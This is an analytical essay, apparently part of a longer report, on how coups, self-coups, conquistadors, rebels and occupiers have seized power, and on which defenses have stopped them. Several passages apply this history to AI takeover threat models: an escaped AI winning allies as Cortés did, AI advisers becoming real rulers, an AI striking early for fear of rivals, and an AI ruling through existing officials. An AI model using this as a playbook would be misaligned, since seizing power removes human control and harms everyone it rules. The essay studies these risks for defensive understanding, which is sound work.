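The decree, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* quotes, was hard to read as innocent. South Koreans also remembered martial law as an autocrat's tool, and no president had declared it since 1979, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. In terms of the judge's calculation, Yoon took all ten steps in one announcement, which gave everyone a reason to resist even if they were unlikely to succeed.

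Yoon's attempt nearly succeeded. The Assembly's motion needed 151 votes and would have failed if soldiers and police had kept out 40 more members. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* reports that Yoon's forces had plans to arrest the leaders of both main parties and that the speaker had to climb a wall to get in. It concludes that only the soldiers' restraint prevented a complete takeover. In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), the political scientist Kang Won-taek attributes some of this restraint to the memory of May 1980, when the army killed protesters in the city of Gwangju.

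OPB points out that the National Assembly can demand an end to martial law but cannot veto the declaration, and Yoon took more than three hours to comply with its vote. The vote probably mattered because people across the country watched it live, which made the Assembly's rejection of the order common knowledge among officers. The king's broadcast in Spain had done the same for his rejection of the coup there.

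Chin and Wright find it very unusual that Yoon acted without the support of his own party's leaders. Eighteen of its 108 legislators voted against him that night. Yet most of the party protected him by walking out of the first impeachment vote on December 7. The second passed a week later with 204 votes, only four more than it needed. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. Prosecutors charged him with leading an insurrection, for which South Korean law allows only death or life imprisonment.

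### Peru, 1992 and 2022

Two presidents of Peru tried to close Congress, and only one succeeded.

| | Peru, April 1992 | Peru, December 2022 | South Korea, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Alberto Fujimori | Pedro Castillo | Yoon Suk Yeol |
| Support in the legislature | Minority | Minority | Minority |
| Armed forces | Surrounded Congress with tanks | Publicly refused to help | Entered the Assembly but did not stop the vote |
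| Public reaction | About 80% approved | Little support | About 85% disapproved |
| Result | Ruled until 2000 | Lost office within hours | Impeached after 11 days |

All three presidents faced hostile legislatures, which helps explain why they acted but not why only Fujimori succeeded. Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that military backing determines whether such attempts succeed. In their nine democratic cases, the military backed every successful attempt and only one of the failed ones. Castillo and Yoon acted after that study appeared, and both results fit its argument.

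Officers are more willing to back a president when they expect little resistance. This may help explain why the army backed Fujimori, who closed an unpopular Congress during a war with the Shining Path guerrillas. But Peru's Congress was even less popular than Castillo in 2022, so an unpopular legislature is not enough to win the army's support. Hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him, Castillo announced that he was closing it. That same day, his ministers resigned, the armed forces and police rejected the order, Congress removed him, and police arrested him.

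Fujimori later used more gradual methods. Under foreign pressure he held elections for a new congress, and the constitution of 1993 allowed him a second term. His allies then passed a law that reinterpreted the constitution to let him run for a third. Zhu dates the takeover to the 1993 constitution because it extended his time in office, while Pion-Berlin and colleagues date it to his use of tanks in 1992.

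Nayib Bukele of El Salvador is the one exception to Pion-Berlin and colleagues' rule about military backing. In February 2020 he entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand a loan for his security plan. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and he withdrew his threat to dissolve the legislature. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count the episode as a failure, but it was the start of what became a successful takeover. A year later his party won a two-thirds majority. On its first day the new legislature dismissed the constitutional judges, and their replacements allowed him to run for a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024.

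## How outsiders with small forces have taken power

For an AI system acting on its own, outsiders who arrived with small forces may be a better comparison than colonels, defense ministers or presidents, who all start inside the state they seize. An AI system has no rank or office, and no soldier has sworn to obey it. Even combat officers, who did much worse than elite officers in the coup data, usually had troops who were used to taking their orders.

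In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (AI Impacts, February 2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses three such outsiders from the early sixteenth century to argue that a takeover might require much less power than people assume. He offers them as counterexamples to a simple model of conquest, in which an AI starts in a laboratory with almost no resources and therefore needs godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

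| Leader | European force | Opponent | What he took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men at landing, 1,000 at the final assault | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Tenochtitlan, a capital of over 200,000 |
| Francisco Pizarro, 1532–1533 | 168 men | The Inca empire, which was larger still | The emperor, then the capital, Cuzco |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1515 | Usually about 1,000 men | States around the Indian Ocean | The ports of Goa, Melaka and Hormuz |

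Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and learned much of what they needed to know on the way. They also fought their own side. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks the three won because their technology and their strategic and diplomatic skill were better than their opponents', though not much better. If he is right, an AI would only have to be as far ahead of its human opponents as Cortés was ahead of the Aztecs, and would not need godlike inventions.

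*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like the ruler everyone else will obey, beats rivals one at a time, and recruits the losers for the next battle. Pizarro, for example, ambushed the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting and took him hostage, and for months the emperor's subjects followed the orders he gave as a prisoner. Kokotajlo's account of conquest is close to Singh's account of coups.

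Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and one sound case is enough to show that. How likely they are depends on why these three men won, which historians have argued about for centuries.

### Who conquered Mexico

In late August 1519, Cortés marched toward Tlaxcala, a confederacy at war with the Aztecs, with 300 Spaniards and a few local allies. Several days of fighting followed, which HistoryNet describes as a near-total defeat for the Spaniards, with 50 of them dead and most of the rest wounded. Their porters could have carried enough ammunition for only about 7 to 12 hours of hard combat, and many of the men wanted to go back to the coast. The Tlaxcalans could have finished them off by surrounding the camp and waiting.

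The confederacy of Tlaxcala allied with the Spaniards. The Aztecs had been encircling it for decades and would probably have conquered it within twenty years. Tlaxcalan commanders had noticed that Spanish guns and crossbows broke up massed formations, which their own weapons could not do. A few Spaniards could therefore open a gap in the Aztec line for thousands of Tlaxcalans to attack through. Domestic politics also favored the alliance, because one of Tlaxcala's four kings stood to gain if a rival's war against the Spaniards failed. HistoryNet estimates that Spaniards never made up more than 1 percent of the forces that fought the Aztecs.

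Many recent historians share this view. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight new books on the conquests and says it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge armies. Local leaders often initiated alliances with the Spaniards and had their own aims. In the later conquest of Guatemala, warriors from Tlaxcala and other Mexican cities again far outnumbered the Spaniards.

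Kokotajlo agrees that allies were crucial and thinks this makes the precedent more worrying. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The Spaniards eventually broke their treaties with their allies and ruled the whole region.

In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, 1,000 Spaniards faced between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztec warriors, but they had between 80,000 and 200,000 allies. The two sides may have been about equal, so the case is less about how a small force beat a large one than about how 1 percent of the winning coalition came to rule the other 99 percent. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels as the Spaniards exploited local ones, and admits that cunning is only part of the answer. Geography probably explains more, since Spain could keep sending ships to Mexico while Tlaxcala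 had no way to reach Spain.

An AI in Cortés's position would need powerful allies who, like the Tlaxcalans, think they can use the newcomer against an enemy they fear more. Rival governments and companies might well be such allies, but they could also refuse. The Tlaxcalans spent several days trying to kill Cortés before they chose to help him.

### Disease and civil war

Readers of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated Old World diseases, to which people in the Americas had no immunity. In response, he added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat in a piece published by AI Impacts.

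The timing in Mexico supports him. Smallpox seems to have arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, who by then had held the emperor Moctezuma hostage for months. It struck Tenochtitlan only after the Spaniards had fled the city, and it killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs.

Before he started reading, Kokotajlo published a list of forecasts, *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. He was 80 percent confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without the disease. Afterward he judged that he had been right, and that the chance might even have been above 50 percent. Writing the forecasts down first was good practice, but he graded them himself, against William Prescott's histories from the 1840s. Dyck wants to remove Prescott's influence because he made bold, well-armed Europeans the main actors and gave everyone else secondary roles.

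Disease mattered more in Peru. An epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and much of his court, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro reached the winner, Atahualpa, just after his victory. Kokotajlo accepts that disease helped start the war, but thinks Pizarro would have done as well if something else had caused it.

That answers the objection about disease well, but it makes the civil war a condition for Pizarro's success. The number of deaths can't be the whole explanation, because an epidemic that killed nine tenths of the Incas would still have left Pizarro outnumbered by thousands to one. Disease and war helped him by breaking chains of command and creating factions that wanted a new protector. Countries are often divided, so this condition is not hard to meet. Even so, the caveat that Kokotajlo withdrew seems right for Peru.

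### How large the advantage was

Albuquerque is the best counterexample for critics who emphasize disease, because no epidemic helped him and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But de Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, finds that the Portuguese advantage was mostly naval. Their ships could carry and fire heavy guns, which few Asian ships could withstand, and Albuquerque took ports by attacking from the sea. He failed to take Aden in 1513. Aden guards the entrance to the Red Sea, so Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success by writing that he had completed his plan to control the region's trade by that year.

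The advantage also faded quickly. A Chinese fleet crushed a Portuguese one in 1522. In 1546 a Portuguese official identified more than 130 cannons that smugglers had supplied to the kingdoms around Cochin. A year later, Governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men to fight the sultan of Gujarat, who had about 5,000. When Castro realized that the sultan was retreating to lure the Portuguese away from their boats, he ordered his men back to the shore, where the sultan declined to fight.

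Some of the most astonishing odds in these stories are false. Portuguese chroniclers claimed that about 100 of their soldiers defended Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus puts the attackers at 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130, with Cochin's own small army beside them. Even without counting that army, the odds were at most about 38 to 1 rather than 800 to 1, which is still impressive. Cortés's men also had reason to exaggerate, because they hoped the Spanish crown would reward them with land and money.

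In the Americas the technological gap was much wider. From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology, followed by steel armor, steel weapons and guns. He added that the small warships the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory. The Aztecs had none of these, so it is odd to call the Spanish advantage modest. Still, the Aztecs were far from helpless. The Spaniards came close to annihilation several times, and many of them swapped their metal armor for the local quilted cotton.

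None of the three cases, then, shows outsiders conquering an empire with a small advantage. Where the Europeans' technological lead was small, they took ports. They conquered empires in the Americas, where their lead was large but well short of godlike, and that is enough to refute the simple model.

Support from home mattered too. Albuquerque was a royal governor who carried out the Portuguese king's plan with the king's ships. Later landings increased the number of Spaniards in Mexico perhaps eightfold, though about half of them died. Kokotajlo rightly replies that Spain and Portugal sent only a small part of their strength. He also notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have won their first audiences with local rulers because they claimed to represent a powerful king. An AI that had escaped from its developer would have no such backer, so people would have less reason to hesitate to attack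 it than those who held back from attacking Cortés for fear of Spain.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked three successes and ignored the failures. He answers that three great conquests by people from one small region, within about thirty years, are unlikely to be luck. The conquistadors also had few comparable targets to fail against, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean. He guessed that a third case like Cortés and Pizarro must exist, searched, and found Albuquerque, whom he had not heard of until the day he began writing.

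The successful guess suggests that the conquests had a common cause. It is little evidence of how often such expeditions succeed, because someone who searches for successes will find them even if most expeditions failed. The three cases also were not independent, since Pizarro consulted Cortés before he left for Peru.

Asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. Counting them alongside the two successes in the Americas gives a success rate of 14 to 25 percent. The reason to count them is that an outsider planning a conquest has to survive long enough to attempt it, though one can argue that they don't count because most never reached an empire.

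Some of the failures had experienced leaders. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. According to Dyck, Alvarado's crossing of the snow-covered Andes was disastrous, and he arrived to find that a rival Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556.

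Outside the Americas, Europeans faced many strong states, and some of their campaigns failed. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, notes that Portugal and the Habsburgs committed huge numbers of men and sums of money to North Africa and gained little. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution mainly by finding local allies and by deferring to powerful states instead of fighting them. If he is right, the conquests are subject to the same selection effect as coups, because Europeans attacked where they saw an opening and otherwise settled for trade.

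*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* draws a different lesson from Cortés's near defeat, which is that an AI that feared its rivals would have reason to strike early. Cortés could have waited for a larger expedition, but another Spaniard might then have conquered Mexico first. People might defeat the first AI that struck early, but others could follow, just as more Europeans would have come to Mexico even if Cortés had died at Tlaxcala.

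### Rebels and mass movements since 1900

Modern states have standing armies, police forces and radios, which make them harder to overthrow than sixteenth-century empires. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the usual source on how outsiders fare against them. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it fully achieved its goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. Of the armed campaigns, 26 percent succeeded, compared with 53 percent of the mostly unarmed ones.

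Unarmed campaigns succeed as often as coups, but they are not small. The average one had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average armed campaign. Chenoweth and Stephan think size is the main reason unarmed campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. Soldiers and officials become less willing to obey the government when their relatives and neighbors are part of a large, peaceful crowd.

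Both rates have since fallen. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of unarmed campaigns and only 8 percent of armed ones had succeeded since 2010. Average peak participation in unarmed campaigns had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. These campaigns had also come to rely too much on street protests, which are easier to organize online than strikes but put less pressure on a government. Governments had also learned to divide and outlast them.

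Even 8 percent is probably too high for a small, new group. The data include only campaigns that reached at least 1,000 participants or, for armed campaigns, about 1,000 battle deaths. They therefore leave out groups that fail early, such as a dozen rebels whom the police arrest in their first month.

A few very small groups have taken power. Fidel Castro landed in Cuba in December 1956 with 81 companions, lost most of them within days, and ruled the country just over two years later. Che Guevara, one of the 81, tried similar methods in the Congo in 1965 and in Bolivia in 1966–67. In Bolivia he had about 50 fighters, attracted almost no local peasants, and died within a year. Castro faced a hated dictator whose army did not want to fight, and other Cuban opposition groups supplied him with recruits, money and weapons. Like Cortés, he needed a divided country and strong local allies. Guevara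 had neither in Bolivia, although he knew far more about guerrilla war than Castro did in 1956.

### Holding what outsiders have taken

One critic who debated Kokotajlo online, drawing on Sharman and the historian Matthew Restall, argued that Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed two unpopular empires but had not conquered Mexico and Peru in the usual sense, because most people there did not come under Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that people have been conquered once they lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if that happens in the first decade and the worst consequences take a century to arrive. This is the right test for AI too, though it is hard to apply at the time. After the Spaniards installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor in Peru, he rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but failed to retake Cuzco. Nobody there could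 have known before he rebelled whether the chance had already passed.

Manco's revolt is an early example of a problem that the political scientist Alexander Downes studies in *Catastrophic Success* (2021), a history of foreign-imposed regime change over the past two centuries. Foreign powers that overthrow a government almost always rule through local leaders, who have to satisfy both their patron and their own people. The two usually want different things. If the leaders please the patron, they risk a revolt or assassination, and if they please the people, the patron may turn on them. The overthrow can also break up the defeated army, leaving thousands of armed, unemployed men with a reason to fight.

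In 2011 Downes reported that more than 40 percent of countries where a foreign power imposed a change of regime had a civil war within ten years. Foreign powers often intervene in countries that are already unstable, so they did not cause all of these wars. But outsiders strong enough to remove a government often fail to end up with a peaceful country.

The American occupations of Japan and Iraq are often contrasted. On August 15, 1945, Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender on the radio, a few hours after a group of officers tried to stop the broadcast. General Douglas MacArthur kept the emperor, the cabinet, the parliament and most of the civil service, and gave his orders through them. Japan's army and navy ministries sent their soldiers home. The occupiers removed about 200,000 people from public life, many of them former officers, and imposed a new constitution, but the same ministries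 kept running the government day to day, and no insurgency followed.

In Iraq, American troops captured Baghdad in April 2003. The next month Paul Bremer, who headed the occupation authority, banned senior members of the deposed Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army. The ban removed tens of thousands of officials, including many teachers and doctors. Dissolving the army left several hundred thousand soldiers without work, and some joined the insurgency that began that summer. By the end of 2011, about 4,500 Americans and well over 100,000 Iraqis had died.

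The United States had about five soldiers per thousand inhabitants in Japan at the end of 1945 and about six per thousand in Iraq in 2003, so the number of troops does not explain the difference. But the countries differed in other ways. Japan had lost a total war and surrendered on its emperor's orders, while Saddam Hussein went into hiding and never surrendered. Iraq was also deeply divided between Sunnis, Shiites and Kurds, many of whom would not have accepted the old army. Bremer has argued that there was no army left to dissolve, because its soldiers had already deserted. That may be true, but the Americans could have called them back, and some American officers were already planning to.

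The two occupations fit Downes's account well. MacArthur used officials whom the Japanese already obeyed, and the defeated army disbanded in an orderly way. Bremer had to build new institutions while armed men from the old ones fought him. An outsider who wants lasting control therefore has good reason to leave a working government in place and give it orders. If an AI system took power this way, ministers, judges and police might keep their jobs.

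## Which defenses have stopped seizures of power

Most of the defenses that have stopped seizures of power depend on somebody refusing to cooperate. A conqueror who leaves ministers, judges and police in their jobs, for instance, needs them to keep working, and any of them might refuse. Several defenses usually operate at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In September 2015, the presidential guard of Burkina Faso detained the country's interim leaders. Crowds protested, unions called a general strike, regular army units marched on the capital, and neighboring presidents flew in to negotiate. The guard gave up within a week. Zunes (2017) counts this among the coups that popular resistance defeated, while the Institute for Security Studies' *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?* credits military threats combined with dialogue.

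### Rival forces

Counterbalancing gives a rival armed force, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a militarized police force, a reason to fight the plotters. To study such forces, the political scientist Erica De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to establish who supervised, staffed and equipped the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (*6+1 Questions*, 2021).

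*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coups against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed, but no less common. In Powell's model, heavy counterbalancing cut the success rate almost in half. Gassebner and colleagues describe the evidence on coup-proofing as mixed. One reason may be that many studies, including theirs, count only coup attempts, and counterbalancing seems to have little effect on how often those occur.

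Separate forces could make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since their commanders rarely meet and a sudden friendship between them would attract attention. These forces could also resist because they expect a coup to leave them worse off. A junta has good reason to disband a guard that the old ruler built for protection, and plotters cannot bind themselves to a promise to keep it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that De Bruin compared 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found that the guards' fear for their future mattered much more than coordination problems.

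This fits the earlier example of the undecided commander, who joined a coup if he put its chance of success above 71 percent. Joining a successful coup was worth 6 to him, and resisting one was worth 2. If the plotters are likely to disband his unit even if he joins, joining might be worth only 3. His threshold then rises to about 91 percent, so he resists unless the plotters look almost certain to win. In Kenya in August 1982, air force men seized the radio station in Nairobi and announced that they had taken over. Paramilitary police and loyal army units fought them, and the coup collapsed within a day.

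A guard can also keep the plotters away from the ruler. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) used data on coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters succeed more often when they capture the leader, and that they capture the leader less often where a presidential guard already exists. Capture may partly be a sign that the regime was already weak. It also doesn't guarantee success. In October 1989 rebel officers in Panama held the dictator Manuel Noriega for several hours, but loyal units arrived and freed him.

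New security forces can provoke the coups they are meant to defeat. De Bruin found that creating one raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana gave his presidential guard better pay and equipment than the army, and army officers who overthrew him in 1966 listed this among their grievances. In Mali, officers overthrew Modibo Keïta in 1968 after he had built up a popular militia. The rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police forces and stayed in power. When De Bruin separated the data by type of force, only new militias and intelligence services clearly raised the risk, so Ghana, where the force was a presidential guard, may not be typical.

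She also says she cannot rule out reverse causation, since rulers tend to build such forces when they already expect a coup. Even if new forces do provoke coup attempts, the number of attempts would have to almost double to cancel the fall in the success rate that Powell estimated, so many rulers would still choose to build them.

Rulers who build a second armed force to guard against their own army may put their subjects at risk, because coups against these rulers more often turn into civil wars. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his army. In April 2019 its commander joined the generals who overthrew him. Four years later the group and the army went to war with each other. The fighting devastated the capital, and more than 12 million people fled their homes.

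Niger has had a similar problem. General Tiani commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew President Bazoum in 2023. In August 2026, soldiers mutinied against Tiani and outnumbered the guards he sent to retake the air base in the capital. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) cites an analyst who said it was unclear who was in control until Russia's Africa Corps intervened, although the corps had only 200 to 300 people in the country. The analyst thought foreign troops repress a mutiny more easily than local troops do. Foreign troops have no comrades on the other side and cannot expect to govern the country afterward. But a ruler who relies on them has to keep their government happy.

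De Bruin limits her conclusions to traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. Counterbalancing does not protect against the person who commands the counterbalancing forces, who in a self-coup is the president.

### The price in fighting ability

Rulers who fear coups also promote loyal officers over able ones, move commanders often, restrict large exercises, and approve even small decisions themselves. These measures make it harder for officers to conspire but also to fight, because a coup requires many of the same skills as a battle. De Bruin credits Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* and Sheena Chestnut Greitens's *Dictators and Their Secret Police* with showing that coup-proofing can weaken armies in battle and encourage security forces to repress civilians.

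Saddam Hussein ran much of Iraq's army this way in the early years of its war with Iran. In February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula. Saddam then feared losing the war more than he feared his officers, and he gave some units better training and their commanders more freedom. In April 1988 they retook the peninsula in about 35 hours. Iran was exhausted by then, and Iraq was using large amounts of chemical weapons, so looser control was only one cause of the victory. Still, Saddam evidently believed that his precautions had been making him lose battles.

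### Soldiers who refuse orders

Democracies mostly rely on soldiers who think that seizing power is wrong. The law supports this belief by requiring soldiers to obey only lawful orders. German law goes further and forbids them to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. But military courts in the United States presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, and a soldier who disobeys can be punished if the order turns out to be lawful.

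This rule is fairly clear when a colonel orders a captain to arrest the president, but much less so when the president orders the army to close the legislature under an emergency decree. When President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament in July 2021, soldiers kept its members out. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* recommends that foreign governments tell armies in advance what to do about "quasi-legal but undemocratic orders", and cut aid to those that help with a self-coup. The United States was slow to cut Tunisia's military aid and reduced it by only half.

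After President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil lost the October 2022 election, he looked for support from the military commanders. The heads of the army and the air force later testified that they had refused to go along with a decree to overturn the result. A witness said that the head of the navy had offered his troops. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug* notes that court documents implicate Bolsonaro himself in coordinating the plot. The Belfer Center cites reports that pressure from the United States was decisive, so it is hard to tell whether the commanders who refused did so out of respect for the constitution or because they feared the consequences of a coup.

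Protests give more evidence about when soldiers refuse orders. Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and Tanja Eschenauer reported in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2018 on 40 nonviolent mass protests in which authoritarian rulers needed the military to stay in power. The military repressed the protesters in almost half of the cases. It staged a coup in six, which generally led to a new dictatorship. In most of the rest it shifted its loyalty to the opposition, and usually the ruler fell and a democracy eventually followed.

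When a dictator orders soldiers to put down a large, peaceful crowd, they are about as likely to obey as to refuse. Their choice depends partly on who they are. In 2011 the Tunisian army, which recruited widely and had few privileges, would not save President Ben Ali. In Syria, units that President Assad had filled with members of his Alawite minority fired on protesters for years. Regimes often protect themselves from coups by recruiting soldiers who have little in common with the public, which also removes the sympathy that might make them hold their fire.

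Teaching soldiers to judge their government is also risky. Turkish law used to give the armed forces a duty to protect the republic, and the generals who took power in 1980 cited that duty to justify their coup. Parliament removed the wording in 2013. The safest norm is that soldiers refuse to take part in an illegal seizure of power but claim no right to decide who should govern.

### Berlin, 1920

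A new government needs other people besides soldiers. On March 13, 1920, a brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin after the German government ordered it to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz led the coup with Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official who declared himself chancellor. Hans von Seeckt, one of the most senior officers in the defense ministry, refused to send troops against other German troops. The government fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart.

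As the German government fled Berlin during Wolfgang Kapp's coup in March 1920, its Social Democratic members called for a general strike. The trade unions organized it, and as many as 12 million workers took part. Within two days Berlin had almost no trains, electricity or newspapers. Many senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. Kapp resigned on March 17 and left for Sweden.

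The Kapp Putsch shows how plotters can win the military contest and still be unable to govern. The government had no forces in Berlin willing to fight, but Kapp faced a general strike and could do little with the ministries in the four days he held them. On a stricter reading, the strike deserves less credit. Lüttwitz had acted in a hurry, Kapp had hardly any program, and many regional commanders were waiting to see who would win. The strike probably helped them decide by showing very publicly that Kapp was failing. If those commanders had joined him on the first day and started shooting strikers, the result could easily have been different.

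Some workers kept resisting after Kapp left. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, tens of thousands formed a "red army" and took over several cities. The government that the strike had saved sent in troops, including units that had sympathized with Kapp, and the troops killed more than a thousand people. A government that asks millions of people to refuse orders may have trouble persuading all of them to obey again.

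### Algiers, 1961

On the night of April 21, 1961, four retired French generals led paratroopers in seizing Algiers because President Charles de Gaulle was preparing to give up Algeria. Two days later, de Gaulle appeared in uniform on television and radio and forbade every French citizen, above all every soldier, to carry out the generals' orders. The prime minister asked Parisians to go to the airfields and reason with any paratroopers who landed. About 10 million workers stopped work for an hour the next day.

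The most important refusals came from inside the army. Most of the soldiers in Algeria were conscripts doing their national service, and many owned transistor radios, so they could hear de Gaulle without their officers' permission. They stayed in their barracks, worked slowly or pretended that equipment had broken down. Pilots flew transport aircraft to France, which kept the plotters from using them to invade. The revolt collapsed on the night of April 25.

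As with the king's broadcast in Spain, each soldier who heard de Gaulle's speech knew that all the others had heard it too. But de Gaulle also had the law and public opinion on his side. About three quarters of voters had supported his Algerian policy in a referendum three months earlier. Several important commanders in Algeria had also refused to join the coup before he spoke, so the generals might have failed without the speech, only more slowly.

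In May 1958 the French army in Algiers had brought down a government. Nobody in Paris then had de Gaulle's authority, and many politicians preferred his return to power to a civil war. The conscripts did not resist in 1958, but they did in 1961 because de Gaulle, whom they trusted, asked them to.

### How often resistance works

In *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (ICNC, 2017), Zunes examined 12 coups that met popular resistance. The resistance won in eight of them, including Bolivia in 1978, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Thailand in 1992. He argues that people should mobilize widely, form alliances, stay nonviolent, refuse to recognize the usurpers, and defend their society rather than a particular building. Most of the resistance was improvised, so he asks how many successful coups a prepared population could have stopped.

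We can't estimate how often civil resistance works from these cases, because Zunes selected them to draw lessons about it. About 250 coup attempts have failed since 1950, and the eight that civil resistance defeated among his cases are a small share of them. Many of the others were over before most people had heard about them. Preparation would plausibly help, but hardly any country has tried it.

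Myanmar is the hardest recent case for advocates of civil resistance. After the army seized power on February 1, 2021, doctors, teachers, bank clerks and railway workers walked out, and huge crowds protested in the cities for weeks. The army shot protesters and kept power, and civil war followed. The generals owned large companies, received money from natural gas, and housed their soldiers apart from civilians. Unlike Kapp, they could let hospitals and banks stop working, at least for a time.

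The public may also support the plotters, in which case mass action helps them. The Baker Institute points out that civilians have helped the leaders of several recent West African coups consolidate power despite foreign opposition.

### Turkey, 2016

On the evening of July 15, 2016, Turkish soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus and took over the state broadcaster, and aircraft later bombed parliament. Shortly after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private television channel by video call on a presenter's phone and asked people to go into the streets. Thousands did, surrounding tanks and filling the main airport in Istanbul. The coup had failed by morning, and about 250 people died opposing it.

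The Turkish government presents the failure of the 2016 coup as a victory of the people over the tanks, but several other things also went wrong for the plotters. An officer had informed the intelligence service that afternoon, and the plotters started hours ahead of schedule, while the streets were still busy. Commandos reached Erdoğan's hotel after he had left. Heavily armed police fought the soldiers. According to the armed forces, only 8,651 of their members, about 1.5 percent, took part. Senior generals denounced the coup on television during the night.

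Most units had shown no sign of joining the coup when Erdoğan spoke, so the crowds can hardly explain why 98.5 percent of the military stayed out. But officers who were still undecided saw that the president was free and that taking control would mean killing many civilians. Most likely, the coup was already in trouble and the crowds made it unrecoverable. Every large party in parliament, even those that detested Erdoğan, also opposed the coup, which made it harder for the plotters to claim to speak for the nation.

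The people who stood in front of the tanks stopped the coup, but they also made it easier for Erdoğan to expand his own power. He used his victory against many people who had nothing to do with the coup. His government arrested opponents, closed media organizations and dismissed more than 125,000 public employees under emergency decrees. In April 2017 he narrowly won a referendum that greatly enlarged the powers of the presidency.

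### Courts, legislatures, elections and the press

Institutions such as courts and legislatures have no troops. They work by declaring with authority that an action is illegal, and they depend on officials and soldiers who care whether it is. They also need time. South Korea's National Assembly took a little over two and a half hours to vote down martial law, which is about as fast as a legislature can act, and soldiers almost kept out enough members to prevent the vote from succeeding.

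Courts usually need days or months to rule. On February 3, 2024, President Macky Sall of Senegal postponed an election that was three weeks away. Twelve days later the Constitutional Council ruled that the delay was illegal. Sall accepted the ruling, and an opposition candidate won the election the following month. After the American election of November 2020, Donald Trump and his allies lost almost all of more than 60 lawsuits in about two months. The judges could finish in time because the law left eleven weeks between the vote and the inauguration, whereas a coup leaves courts only a few hours.

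Some courts never get the chance to act, and others help the people taking power, perhaps because those people are armed. Tunisia's constitution gave a constitutional court the job of reviewing emergency powers like those Saied claimed in 2021, but the court did not exist because politicians had failed for years to agree on its judges. In Madagascar in October 2025, the president fled after an elite unit joined the protests against him. The High Constitutional Court then declared the presidency vacant and transferred power to the unit's colonel, as Saeed and Weldemariam describe in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*.

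Elections are slower still. Polish voters had to wait four years for each chance to remove Law and Justice, and did so at the second. An election also gives a leader who expects to lose a deadline for trying to keep power. Soldiers took over Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, the day before officials were due to announce the results of a presidential election. *Coup d'état continues to surge* (Dersso and Shewadeg, 2025) says that the sitting president arranged the takeover to avoid defeat. If this is right, it was a self-coup, although it appears on most lists as a coup.

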